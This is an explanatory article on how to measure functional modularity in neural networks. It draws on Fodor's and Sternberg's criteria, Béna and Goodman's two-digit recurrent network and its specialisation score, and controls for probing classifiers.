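# Measuring functional modularity in neural networks: probing, ablation and dependence on irrelevant input

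## What makes part of a mind or a network a module

Functional modularity is the degree to which the parts of a system do separate jobs. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how modular the human mind is, and neuroscientists have argued about the brain for longer. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, the learned programs behind image recognition and chatbots. In practice, someone who suspects that part of a trained network has its own job needs a way to show it.

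In animals, the evidence comes from recordings of neural activity, which mostly yield correlations, and from the effects of injuries, though suitable injuries are rare. In an artificial network, an experimenter can record everything and remove anything, in the same network, as often as they like. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) gives this as the main reason for studying modularity in artificial networks. Deciding what the data must show before a part counts as a module is harder than collecting them, and most of the available answers come from the study of minds.

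### Units, weights and two kinds of modularity

An artificial neural network consists of units, each of which holds a number called its activation. Units send their activations to other units along connections, and each connection multiplies the activation it carries by a number called its weight. The receiving unit adds up these products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum to get its own activation. Training gradually adjusts the weights, over many examples, to reduce the errors in the network's output. Researchers normally freeze a trained network before testing it, which means they keep the weights fixed while they feed in inputs and record what happens. They do this because changing the weights during a test would change the network being tested.

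In the simplest networks, activation travels once, from input to output. In a recurrent network, the units also feed back into one another over several time steps, so the activations at each step depend on the current input and the previous step's activations. The hidden state of a group of units is the list of their activations at one time step. For a group of 25 units, this is 25 numbers.

Béna and Goodman's network is a very small test case, with two recurrent modules and a pair of images of handwritten digits as input. In the version that most favours a division of labour, each module receives only one of the images. The network must report one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether they have the same parity (both odd or both even). Neither module can therefore do the whole task alone, but in principle each could recognise its own digit and receive a single bit from the other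 module indicating whether the other digit is odd or even. Connections inside a module are dense. The experimenters choose the number of connections between modules, from one in each direction to all the possible ones, which is 625 each way for modules of 25 units.

That choice fixes the network's structural modularity, the degree to which connections are dense within parts and sparse between them. One can compute it from the wiring alone. Functional modularity depends on what the parts do, which the wiring alone does not establish. Two parts with few connections between them may still do the same work. In the two-digit network, Béna and Goodman found only weak specialisation at levels of structural modularity that would usually count as high. Specialisation rose sharply only when the connections between the modules were close to the minimum. They also cite work on other networks in which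 specialised function appears without modular wiring. A wiring diagram may therefore suggest where to look for modules, but showing that they are functional modules requires other evidence.

### Fodor's nine features

Much of the vocabulary for that case comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, set out to rehabilitate faculty psychology, the old view that many fundamentally different mechanisms underlie mental life. His particular hero was Franz Joseph Gall, whom most people remember, if at all, for phrenology. Gall had rejected general-purpose faculties such as memory and judgement in favour of faculties with a subject matter, one for music and another for mathematics, each with its own resources. Fodor's modules are recognisably descendants of Gall's faculties. He described them by nine features, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity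 of Mind* (2009) lists in his order:

1. Domain specificity: the system deals with a narrow range of inputs, such as faces, colours or the structure of sentences.
2. Mandatory operation: the right stimulus sets the system going whatever the person wants. English speakers cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
3. Limited central accessibility: the intermediate steps are closed to introspection. A listener is aware of what a sentence means and unaware of the analysis of sound and grammar that led there.
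4. Fast processing, which for Fodor meant roughly half a second or less.
5. Informational encapsulation: while it works, the system cannot draw on information stored elsewhere. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with differently pointing arrowheads go on looking unequal to a viewer who has just measured them.
6. Shallow outputs: what the system delivers is cheap to compute and fairly general. Vision might deliver "dog"; it would not deliver "proton".
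7. Fixed neural architecture: the system has its own dedicated circuitry.
8. Characteristic breakdown patterns: damage can remove one ability and leave the rest, as in prosopagnosia, the loss of face recognition in people whose cognition is otherwise normal.
9. Characteristic pace and sequence of development, as when children produce single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24.

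Fodor wrote that modularity "ought to admit of degrees", and by calling a system modular he meant that it was so "to some interesting extent". He denied that he was defining a term, and he did not intend his list of features as a checklist. Some features also matter more than others. Fodor introduced encapsulation as perhaps the most important aspect of modularity, and the Stanford entry treats it as more or less essential, partly because it helps to explain other items on the list. A system that has little information to consult can finish quickly and with little computation, and if it has no access to a person's wishes it will run regardless of them. Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, puts domain specificity next to encapsulation at the centre of Fodor's view and regards many of the remaining features as symptoms of these two.

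Fodor's notion of a module admits of degrees, which suits measurement, but he supplied no weights and no threshold. Two people could therefore agree about every feature of a system and still disagree about whether it is a module. Colombo (2013) points out in *Moving forward and beyond the modularity debate* that Fodor meant his modules to characterise only a fragment of the mind, which included perception, motor control and language but not reasoning or decision-making. Fodor chose features that suit human vision and speech, so researchers need to sort out which ones apply to a network that reads digits.

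### Four criteria for a network

Béna and Goodman keep four properties, which they present as belonging to Fodor's definition as "refined in" *The Organisation of Mind* (2011), by Tim Shallice and Richard Cooper. The first, in Béna and Goodman's wording, is that a module should carry only a sub-function of a more complex overall function. The second is domain specificity, which means that a module should respond to and operate on only specific types of input. The third is separate modifiability, which means that impairing one module should not affect how another functions. The fourth is information encapsulation, which means that a module should have restricted access to information outside its own state. A thermostat, for example, has only its own temperature reading, so it turns the heating on when the room cools, even if the family has just opened the windows on purpose.

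(The methods section of the paper swaps the numbers of domain specificity and separate modifiability, so it is safer to go by the names.)

Two of the four criteria, domain specificity and encapsulation, come directly from Fodor's list. The sub-function criterion is not on it, and is closer to the minimal idea of a module that almost everyone in the debate shares. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, expresses this idea as parts that are "independent in some sense, and functionally distinct".

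The term "separate modifiability" comes from the psychologist Saul Sternberg. Among Fodor's features of modules, the closest is the eighth, characteristic breakdown. Sternberg (1999) proposed looking for parts of a mental process that are modular in the sense of being separately modifiable. Two subprocesses A and B are modules in this sense if and only if each can change independently of the other. The evidence is a pair of experimental factors, one that influences A but not B and another that influences B but not A.

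One of Sternberg's examples, an experiment by Smulders and colleagues from 1995, shows how much this requires. People saw a digit that told them which hand to respond with. The experimenters varied the quality of the image and whether the response was one keystroke or a string of three. They used electrical recordings from the scalp to split each reaction time at the moment when activity in the motor cortex began to favour one hand. Image quality changed the first part by 34 milliseconds and the second by 1. Response complexity changed the first part by 4 milliseconds and the second by 21. Sternberg takes this as evidence for two modules in sequence, one that interprets the stimulus and one that initiates the response. His conclusion depends on the two small effects as much as on the two large ones, and he warns that a failed significance test is poor evidence that an effect is absent, because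 the experiment might have been too noisy to detect it. One needs an estimate of how large the undetected effect could still be. The same warning applies to any claim that damage to one part of a network "spares" another.

Sternberg's criterion probably came to be included in a list credited to Fodor through Shallice and Cooper. Bergeron's *Functional independence and cognitive architecture* cites their book, together with Sternberg and the philosopher Peter Carruthers, for the view that modules are, in the weakest sense, dissociable or separately modifiable components. But the criterion is now applied differently. Sternberg was mostly concerned with processes, which unfold in time and can be drawn as a flow chart. He complained that people confuse them with processors, which are parts of a machine and can be drawn as a circuit diagram. A group of units in a network is a processor. Sternberg's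 factors also make quantitative changes to a process that otherwise stays the same, whereas Béna and Goodman speak of impairment and test for it by masking a module's entire state. Their test is closer to neurology than to Sternberg's own experiments. The classic evidence in neurology is a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one job and spares another, and damage elsewhere does the reverse.

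Separate modifiability may also be too strict a criterion. Bergeron's example is Broca's area, a brain region that, on one account, contributes to speech by sequencing speech sounds it receives from another region, the superior temporal sulcus. Damage to the sulcus would disrupt that contribution, so the two regions are not dissociable with respect to speech. Yet Broca's area could still sequence sounds that reached it by another route. Bergeron calls a system functionally independent of another, with respect to a certain operation, if it performs that operation and could do so even if no part of the other system were working. The two-digit network has a mild form of the same problem, because even a module that recognises its own digit perfectly needs one bit from its neighbour for the network to answer correctly. If damage to the neighbour makes the final answer wrong, the module may still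 be able to recognise its digit but lack the correct bit. This is a reason to test digit recognition separately as well as success at the whole task.

The other features on Fodor's list drop out. Béna and Goodman do not argue for each omission, but the reasons are easy to supply. Requiring innateness would disqualify every trained network, because such a network acquires any division of labour by learning (the wiring that designers fix in advance is the closest thing to an exception). The characteristic timetable of development is excluded for the same reason. Speed cannot separate one module from another when both update once per time step. Mandatory operation is trivial in a network of this kind because each unit automatically computes on whatever reaches it. The Stanford entry concedes that the meaning of "shallow outputs" is unclear even for people, and ten digits do not obviously range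 from shallow concepts like "dog" to deeper ones like "proton". Limited central accessibility presupposes a central system that could introspect. Fixed neural architecture survives, in a way, as structural modularity, which is best kept separate from functional modularity so that one can ask whether the first produces the second.

Leaving out speed, mandatoriness and shallowness loses little if the Stanford entry is right that they are partly consequences of encapsulation. But the definition then depends heavily on encapsulation, the only one of the four criteria for which Béna and Goodman give no separate measure.

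### What starts a module and what it may consult

Domain specificity and encapsulation are easy to confuse because both restrict information. Samuels distinguishes them by when the restriction applies. Domain specificity limits which inputs a mechanism can process, while encapsulation limits what information it can use once it has started processing an input. A spam filter that processes only email but checks each message against the owner's calendar, contacts and purchases is domain specific but poorly encapsulated. A photocopier is encapsulated but not domain specific, because it copies anything placed on the glass and uses only the information on the page.

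The distinction depends on a prior decision about what counts as an input. The Stanford entry rules out counting everything a system draws on while working, because every system would then be trivially encapsulated. The McGurk effect, in which people who watch a speaker mouth "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba" report hearing "da", can be read as either a failure of encapsulation or consistent with it. If speech perception is a hearing system, it has used visual information and encapsulation has failed, but if it is a system with two input channels, the moving lips are part of its input and encapsulation is intact. Positing two input channels does not always preserve encapsulation. People who see one flash together with two beeps often report two flashes, and there is no plausible single system, with a domain of its own, to which both the flash and the beeps would be proper inputs.

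In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), the anthropologist Clark Barrett and the psychologist Robert Kurzban compare Fodor's module to a pipe. Domain specificity concerns what may enter the pipe, and encapsulation concerns whether anything outside can interfere further along. They argue that without the pipe, the two criteria become hard to tell apart, because any influence on the processing can be redescribed as an input.

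In most of Béna and Goodman's experiments on recurrent networks, the image enters afresh at every time step, and signals from the other module can arrive during processing. Each unit adds both into the same weighted sum, which doesn't distinguish input from outside information. The experimenter therefore has to draw the line, most naturally at the connections between the modules. Under that convention, a module can be domain specific without being encapsulated. In another version that Béna and Goodman built, both images go to both modules. A module whose state reflects only the first image is then domain specific, because it had the second one available and didn't use it. Whether it is encapsulated depends on what it receives from the other module, so tests for encapsulation need to isolate the signals between the two.

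### Specialisation as the only criterion

Barrett and Kurzban think that functional specialisation makes something a module, and that whether it is also encapsulated, automatic or fast depends on its job. They draw an analogy with anatomy, where biologists regard skin, the liver, the eyes and the aorta as modular structures even though no checklist of abstract features covers them all. On this view, an experiment that finds one of Fodor's features missing does not show that the system is not a module. Domain specificity follows from specialisation, because a mechanism that handles information in a specialised way can only process information of a suitable form. But a module need not be encapsulated, since an internet search engine, for example, is highly specialised and has access to the whole internet.

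Barrett and Kurzban also answer Fodor's argument that if one device handles triangles and another handles squares, a more general device must first sort the shapes and send each to the right place. They reply that many enzymes float in a common pool of molecules and each binds only what fits it, with no sorter. In the version of the two-digit network with shared images, two modules that both receive both digits, and each come to handle one, would divide labour in this way.

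The view has much to recommend it, especially as a corrective to checklists, but it does not apply to networks as it stands. By "function" Barrett and Kurzban explicitly mean an evolved function, an effect for which natural selection favoured the mechanism, and networks have no such history. Training is at least analogous to selection, since it favours some weights over others according to their effect on the error, but it acts on the network's whole output and does not assign functions to the parts. The view is also very permissive. Barrett and Kurzban consider it unhelpful to ask whether a system "is or is not" modular and would rather ask what its computational properties are. That may well be the better question for a psychologist, but someone comparing two networks, or one network before and after a change in its wiring, still needs a criterion that a part can fail.

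The disagreement has practical consequences, as one of Béna and Goodman's results shows. In one version of their network, each module has its own output, and the module with the largest output determines the answer. These networks often ended up with one module that could identify both digits and made the decisions, while the other supplied it with context. By the measure "one digit per module" this is weak specialisation, so the networks scored lower. It is also, fairly plainly, a division of labour, and nothing in Barrett and Kurzban's definition excludes it. Béna and Goodman write that one could call it a form of specialisation in its own right, but that their metrics do not detect it.

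## Choosing the modules, the sub-functions and the score

Béna and Goodman's metrics missed the split between a deciding module and a context-providing one because the metrics only concern digits, not roles such as deciding. Any measurement of functional modularity starts with the experimenter choosing which parts might be modules and which jobs they might divide among themselves. The experimenter then makes a table with a row for each part and a column for each job, and each cell holds a number for the strength of the link between that part and that job. The result is calculated from this table, so it may miss a division of labour between parts or jobs that nobody listed.

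Researchers should state their choices of modules, sub-functions and score explicitly because the field has not settled them. In the doctoral thesis *Physical constraints and functional demands shape modular neuromorphic intelligence*, Béna (2026) still calls modularity an elusive concept whose definitions vary between fields.

### Naming the parts and the jobs

The parts of the two-digit network are easy to name because the experimenters built them: they are the two densely connected groups of units. Even here the choice has a cost. Béna and Goodman concede that by looking only at these two groups they could miss specialised structures that spread across both. (In most networks nobody has marked any groups at all, and finding candidates is a problem of its own.)

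Béna and Goodman's general method for choosing sub-functions treats the environment as a set of underlying variables. They call the variables that matter to the task decision variables. The others, such as the slant of someone's handwriting, matter only for reconstructing the exact image. The whole task is then a computation on the decision variables, and each sub-function recovers one of them from the input. In the two-digit network, this gives two sub-functions, recognising the first digit and recognising the second.

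The method is sensible, but other lists of sub-functions are possible. One could add a column for checking whether the parities match, or one for deciding which digit to report. The second would probably have revealed the networks in which one module handled that decision.

The sub-functions also have to vary independently. If the two images always showed the same digit, any module that recognised one would recognise the other, and the two columns of the table would be identical whatever the network did. Béna and Goodman vary how often the digits match and find that a strong tendency to match prevents specialisation. Part of this effect presumably reflects how networks learn, but if the test pairs match as often as the training pairs, part of it comes from the measurement, because reading one digit from a module is enough to guess the other more often. In another variant, they replace the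 digits with handwritten letters drawn from two separate sets, so that learning to read one helps less with the other, and the modules specialise more.

### The two-digit network

Each module is a single layer of n units, all connected to one another, with n = 25 in the main experiment. The fraction p is the number of connections from one module to the other divided by the n² possible ones, and it is the same in both directions. With 25 units per module, a single connection each way means p = 1/625.

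The 2021 version of the study, Béna and Goodman's *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, specifies that each unit applies tanh to its weighted sum, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1. It used 100 units per module and five steps, while the 2025 version runs for two to five steps, usually with the same images at every step. Signals between modules arrive one step late, so a module with its own separate image has no information about the other image on the first step.

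The fraction p also fixes the structural modularity of the network, which Béna and Goodman measure with a standard quantity called Q. It is the share of connections that lie inside modules, minus the share one would expect if the same connections were rewired at random. Here the first share is 1/(1 + p) and the second is 1/2, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2

This scale is awkward for sparse networks because nearly all the networks of interest fall in the top fifth of its range. At p = 0.1, or about 62 connections each way, Q is already 0.41, and reducing this to a single connection each way raises Q only to 0.498.

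The images and the outputs can each be separate or shared. Béna and Goodman use three of the combinations: everything separate, separate images with a shared output, and everything shared. Any of these can also have a bottleneck, which is a layer of only five units between the modules and the output.

With separate outputs, each module scores every possible answer, and the largest score determines the network's answer. During training, the error directly corrects the module that produced that score and reaches the other module only through the connections between them. Béna and Goodman chose this arrangement to minimize other interactions between the modules, so that the network would have to use the sparse connections.

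### The parity rule

The network must report the first digit if both digits have the same parity and the second digit otherwise. In Béna and Goodman's example, the digits are 0 and 3. One is even and the other is odd, so the right answer is the second digit, 3. For 4 and 8, which are both even, the answer would be 4.

(The equation in the paper has the rule the other way round and would give 0 for the first pair. The 2021 version has the same mismatch between its equation and its text. It does no harm to the results, because in 2025 the networks learn both versions of the rule at once.)

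Training on both the rule and its mirror image evens out an imbalance in the task. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 50 have matching parity, including the ten pairs that show the same digit twice. Under the rule as stated in words, the second digit is the right answer for the 50 mixed pairs and also for the ten doubles. A network that always reported the second digit would therefore score 60%, against 50% for one that always reported the first. In 2021 Béna and Goodman had instead left out the doubles and the ten pairs in which the second digit is one more than the first (counting 0 as the successor of 9), which leaves 40 pairs of each kind.

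The parity rule is designed to make the modules communicate, but only a little. Suppose that each module receives one image and has its own output, and that the network solves the task in an ideally modular way. Module 0 recognises the 0 and passes on "even", while module 1 recognises the 3 and passes on "odd". Each module can now determine that the parities differ, so module 1 gives a high score to the answer 3 and module 0 keeps all its scores low. Each module has sent only its digit's parity, which takes one bit, whereas identifying one digit out of ten takes about 3.3 bits.

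Béna and Goodman say that this account is somewhat idealised. The network doesn't limit a message to one bit. A connection carries a number between −1 and 1, and a new one at each step, so even a single connection could in principle transmit which digit the other module had received. The one-bit argument shows that a modular solution exists at extreme levels of sparsity, but experiments are needed to determine whether training finds it.

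### Which measure goes with which criterion

To fill the table, Béna and Goodman use three measures, each tied to one of their four criteria for a module.

| Criterion | Measure | The link between a module and a digit is strong when |
|---|---|---|
| Carries only a sub-function | Probing | a newly trained classifier can read the digit from that module alone |
| Separate modifiability | Ablation | masking the module ruins recognition of the digit |
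| Domain specificity | Hidden-state correlation | the module's hidden state stays similar across inputs that share the digit |
| Information encapsulation | None | |

The set of measures has changed over time. In 2021 the second measure used weight masks, which are learned on/off patterns that keep only the weights needed for a chosen task. Béna and Goodman wrote then that none of their measures was entirely satisfactory on its own, and they relied on agreement between the measures.

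The empty cell for encapsulation is a little surprising, since Béna and Goodman list it among the properties that researchers can investigate in artificial networks. Other cells in the table contain some evidence about it. When each module has its own image, module 0 can only get information about the second digit from module 1, so the probing result for module 0 and the second digit partly reflects leakage. That result can't be used to measure leakage when both modules receive both images, because module 0 could have got the information straight from the input.

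### From four numbers to one

With two modules and two digits, each measure gives four numbers. Béna and Goodman write M(m, k) for the strength of the link between module m and digit k. Both are numbered from 0, so digit 0 is the first digit of the pair. They combine the four numbers in three steps.

The first step corrects for the base value b, the value that the measure takes when there is no link at all. For probing and ablation Béna and Goodman use chance accuracy, which is 0.1 with ten digits. For hidden-state correlation they use the average correlation between hidden states over all pairs of inputs. The corrected link is

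(M − b) / (1 − b)

which is 0 when there is no link and 1 when the link is perfect. For accuracies the formula has a simple reading. If a classifier knows the answer for a fraction q of the images and guesses blindly on the rest, its accuracy will be q + (1 − q)b, and the formula recovers q. An accuracy of 0.28 thus amounts to knowing the digit 20% of the time.

The second step subtracts each module's corrected link to digit 1 from its corrected link to digit 0. The result is Fᵐ, where the superscript m labels the module. Fᵐ is 1 for a module fully specialised on digit 0 and −1 for one fully specialised on digit 1.

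The third step compares the modules:

F = |F⁰ − F¹| / 2

This specialisation score reaches 1 only when the two modules are complete specialists on opposite digits.

Suppose that probes read digit 0 and digit 1 from module 0 with accuracies of 0.91 and 0.28, and from module 1 with accuracies of 0.37 and 0.91. The corrected links are 0.9 and 0.2 for module 0, and 0.3 and 0.9 for module 1. So F⁰ is 0.7, F¹ is −0.6, and F is 1.3/2, or 0.65. The modules seem to divide the two digits between them fairly clearly, with some overlap.

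F is half the difference between the summed strengths of the links that a neat division of labour would make strong and those of the links it would make weak. Here, F = ½[(0.9 + 0.9) − (0.2 + 0.3)] = 0.65. The score is therefore high for the same crossed pattern that neurologists look for in a double dissociation.

The base value b only rescales this score. Both digits have the same chance level, so b cancels when one link is subtracted from the other, leaving only a division by 0.9. The correction becomes important when the jobs have different chance levels. An accuracy of 0.55 gives a corrected link of 0.5 for a digit, but only 0.1 for a parity judgement, where guessing is right half the time. A table that mixed digits and parity without the correction would be badly misleading.

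In this task, even a perfectly modular network would have a probing score below 1. In the ideal one-bit solution, each module holds its own digit and the parity of the other. Parity narrows the other digit from ten candidates to five, so a good probe will name it correctly one time in five. That accuracy of 0.2 gives a corrected link of 1/9 and a probing score of 8/9, about 0.89. A score of 1 would mean that a probe could not read even the parity bit from the module that had received it.

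The score uses an absolute value because, when both modules receive both images, it doesn't matter which module takes which digit. But this makes a true zero hard to get, since every random fluctuation becomes a positive number. If F⁰ − F¹ scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 across a batch of networks with no specialisation at all, their average F would still be about 0.04. Interpreting a small positive average therefore requires comparing it with the average for networks known to have no division of labour, or checking the signs of F⁰ and F¹ in the individual networks.

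### Three ways to score zero

A low F is also ambiguous in a more serious way, which averaging cannot fix. Very different networks can all score exactly zero, as these invented tables of corrected links show.

| Situation | Module 0: digit 0, digit 1 | Module 1: digit 0, digit 1 | F⁰ | F¹ | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two generalists | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two copies of one specialist | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
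| One module does everything | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the two generalists fit the usual idea of a network without specialised parts. Two copies of one specialist can occur for part of a run, even though a network in which neither module recognised the second digit could not do the task. In one experiment Béna and Goodman switch the images on at random times, and while only one digit is visible, both modules begin to specialise on it. For that experiment they rightly plot each module's own score over time, because the two specialisations would cancel out in F.

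When one module does everything, the per-module scores don't help either. A module that contains full information about both digits and a module that contains none about either both have an Fᵐ of zero, because the subtraction measures only the imbalance between the digits. The table of four links distinguishes these cases.

The two-digit network tends towards a milder version of this. In the supplement to their study, Béna and Goodman track which module makes the decisions over 30 rounds of training, in networks with separate outputs and between one and all 625 connections each way. Networks with more connections rely more on a single decision-maker. If each module has its own image, the other module will normally still recognise its own digit, so the corrected links might be 0.9 and 0.9 for the decision-maker and 0 and 0.9 for the other module. This gives an F of 0.45. Two partial specialists,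 each with 0.9 for its own digit and 0.45 for the other, have the same F, so the score alone can't distinguish a network with one generalist and one specialist from a symmetrical one with considerable overlap.

So F is reasonable for summarizing hundreds of networks in a graph, but it describes any single network poorly. A high value is informative because only the crossed pattern can produce it. A low or middling value should be reported with the four numbers behind it, which takes no extra work.

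### The ratio score of 2021

Béna and Goodman originally used a different formula. For each module they took the raw link to its own digit, a, and the raw link to the other module's digit, c, and computed

(a − c) / (a + c)

They describe this score as running from 1, for a module fully specialised on its own digit, to −1, for one fully specialised on the other. The score cannot reach either end when it is computed from accuracies, because chance accuracy is not subtracted. A perfect specialist, with an accuracy of 1 on its own digit and a chance accuracy of 0.1 on the other, scores 0.9/1.1, or 0.82.

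The division is a bigger problem than the low ceiling. A module that has learned almost nothing, with accuracies of 0.15 and 0.10, gets a ratio score of 0.05/0.25, or 0.2, which looks like modest specialisation. A module with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.90 has the same gap but scores 0.03. The 2025 formula gives both modules 0.06. The ratio therefore magnifies small differences when performance is poor, which is also when they are most likely to be noise.

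Subtracting chance first and keeping the ratio would make this worse, because the nearly useless module would then have corrected links of about 0.06 and 0, giving it a perfect ratio of 1. The improvement in 2025 came as much from replacing the ratio with a difference as from the base value.

Correlations can also be negative, which can push the ratio score far outside its intended range. A module with correlations of 0.3 and −0.2, for example, would score 5. The two formulas give closer scores for typical accuracies. Module 0 in the worked example, with accuracies of 0.91 and 0.28, scores 0.53 by the ratio and 0.70 by the difference. The scales still differ, so a change between the 2021 and 2025 figures doesn't show that the networks changed.

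## Probing: what can be read from a module's activity

The accuracies in the specialisation score come from probes, small classifiers trained to read one variable from the hidden state of a frozen network. Béna and Goodman rely on this measure for most of their 2025 results. Its main difficulty is that a probe's accuracy may be high either because the module recognised its digit or because it passed on enough of the image for the probe to recognise the digit itself.

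### The procedure

For the two-digit network, the procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Feed it many pairs of images and record the hidden state of module 0 for each pair.
3. Train a new classifier to name the first digit from those hidden states alone.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on images that it has not seen.
5. Train and test another classifier for the second digit, then do the same for module 1.

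Module 0 counts as specialised on the first digit if probes trained on its activity predict that digit accurately but predict the second digit little better than chance. The low accuracy on the second digit matters as much as the high accuracy on the first, because a module should perform only a sub-function.

The module's own output can't replace a probe. As Béna and Goodman pointed out in 2021, a module trained on the parity rule would still give the parity answer even if it were scored on a single digit. In step 4, a test set of new pairs may still contain images from the probe's training set, because the same image can appear in many pairs, and the probe could do well on those images by memorizing them.

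### A random network that passed the test

In 2021, Béna and Goodman first tried this procedure by keeping the recurrent weights of each 100-unit module fixed and retraining only the linear readout, the layer that turns the hidden state into ten scores. The retrained readout was highly accurate even when the recurrent weights were random and untrained, so its accuracy could not be used to measure what the modules had learned.

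The full hidden state contains much information about the original image, as well as the result of any computation. Random weights scramble an image but preserve much of its information. A hundred different weighted sums of the pixels are still enough to distinguish a 3 from a 7, and digit recognition is easy enough that a linear classifier can identify the digit from those sums.

Besides inflating accuracies, this problem could produce a high specialisation score. Suppose that each module receives its own image and that only one random connection runs each way between the modules. Module 0 then contains a scrambled copy of the first image and almost nothing about the second, and module 1 the reverse. Probes would decode each image well from one module and poorly from the other, as they would under a perfect division of labour, even if the network were untrained. With more connections, more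 of each image would reach the other module and the score would fall. Béna and Goodman report roughly this curve for trained networks, so it matters whether their probes measure recognition or just the presence of the image.

### Five units instead of a hundred

To fix this, they inserted the five-unit bottleneck between each module and its readout, then trained the network on the whole task. Next, they froze everything except the connections from the five units to the ten outputs, reset those connections, and retrained them to identify one digit.

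This leaves the probe with 60 adjustable numbers (50 weights and 10 biases), compared with 1,010 for the full readout. The probe also reads only five combinations of the 100 units, already fixed by training on the parity task, so it can't search the full state for leftover traces of the image. Béna and Goodman argue that five units are enough to represent which digit an image shows but too few to represent much else about a 784-pixel image.

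The inspiration was the information bottleneck, an idea from information theory about what makes a good summary. Let X be the input, Y the variable of interest and T a summary of X. The mutual information I(X;T) is the number of bits by which knowing T reduces uncertainty about X. A good summary retains as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about X, which one can write as minimising

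I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β sets how many bits about the input one will accept for a bit about the variable of interest. An ideal summary of a digit image would hold the 3.3 bits that identify the digit and discard the slant and thickness of the strokes.

A five-unit layer only approximates this, because training does not explicitly minimise I(X;T) and five continuous activations can in principle encode far more than 3.3 bits. The random network tests whether the layer is narrow enough. If the probe still does well when every weight before it is random, the bottleneck is too wide.

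The bottleneck also changes the network under study. In 2025 Béna and Goodman found that networks with a bottleneck specialised more. They suggest that a narrow output layer can do less of the computation, which leaves more for the modules. This makes the bottleneck a poor tool for measuring networks that were trained without one, so the experimenter has to limit the probe in some other way.

### How powerful the probe should be

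Most research on limiting probes concerns language models. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, a model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from that list, choosing among 45 tags. To find out how much the probes could achieve by themselves, they added a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

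A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags, but it could memorise nearly all the random ones. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, made no consistent difference.

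The argument for larger probes is that a network may encode a variable in a form that no linear probe can read. Hewitt and Liang found some evidence of this when they trained probes to identify the word on which each word grammatically depends. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, while a bilinear probe, the nearest equivalent of a linear one for this task, scored 89.0%.

A linear probe is the default choice for the two-digit network because each module's own readout is linear, so the probe finds information the readout could use without further processing. If a deeper probe finds much more, both results are worth reporting, since the difference may be information that needs more processing before the readout could use it.

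The amount of training data has a similar effect to the size of the probe, since general rules usually take fewer examples to learn than a long list of exceptions. When Hewitt and Liang cut the training set from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 or 400, selectivity for parts of speech rose with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy for grammatical dependence fell substantially. There is therefore no correct size, and Béna and Goodman concede that their own metric depends on choices such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Within one network, it is sensible to use identical settings for all four probes.

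### Which layer and which moment

The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of probe. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first recurrent layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identities are easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses them as a shortcut. If so, the second layer may represent parts of speech better despite its lower accuracy.

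Each module in the two-digit network has one layer, with a new hidden state at every time step. Béna and Goodman probed every step and varied when communication between the modules began. In densely connected networks, specialisation dropped as soon as communication began and then stayed level. With noisy images, which provided new information at each step, it kept falling. Probing only the final step would not reveal that these modules had started out specialised. Because specialisation can change during a run, a single figure for the whole run should be reported with the time step it comes from.

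### Controls and what each can detect

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels, so that each hidden state gets a random digit. Accuracy on unseen images should then fall to 0.1, and if it doesn't, the test data have probably leaked into the training data. Shuffling would not have exposed the 2021 problem, because it breaks the link between image and digit that the random network's readout depended on.

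An untrained network with the same wiring does expose it, though this baseline can be strong. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's trained word representations, and a linear probe read parts of speech from it with 96.3% accuracy, within a point of both trained layers. Selectivity on the untrained layer was only 20.6, however, so the probe was probably relying more on word identity there than on the trained layers.

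A control task can also change the conclusion about a module. A control task for digits needs something to take the place of the word. Giving the ten digits random labels doesn't work, because if every 3 is labeled 7 and every 7 is labeled 1, the probe still has to tell the same digits apart. It works better to label individual images. One can take 1,000 images for each position, 100 of each digit, and give each image a random label from 0 to 9, then train a probe on some pairs of these images and test it on new pairs of the same images. A probe that could read only the digit would score about 0.15, by guessing the most common label among the 100 images of that digit.

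Suppose that both modules receive both images, and that a large probe on module 0 gives these invented results, with the same split of pairs for both tasks:

| Image | Accuracy for the digit | Accuracy for the random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Judged by accuracy alone, module 0 is a generalist, since its corrected links differ by only 0.07. The control task suggests instead that it specialises in the first digit and also passes along a fairly raw copy of the second image. The module's state retains little about the first image except the digit, but it retains enough detail about the second for the probe to tell individual images apart. The probe, rather than the module, may well be recognising the second digit.

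This is good evidence but not proof, since a module could recognise a digit and also keep the image. A useful check would be to run the same digit probe on the untrained network. If the probe also reads the second digit with an accuracy of 0.90 there, training has not improved that accuracy.

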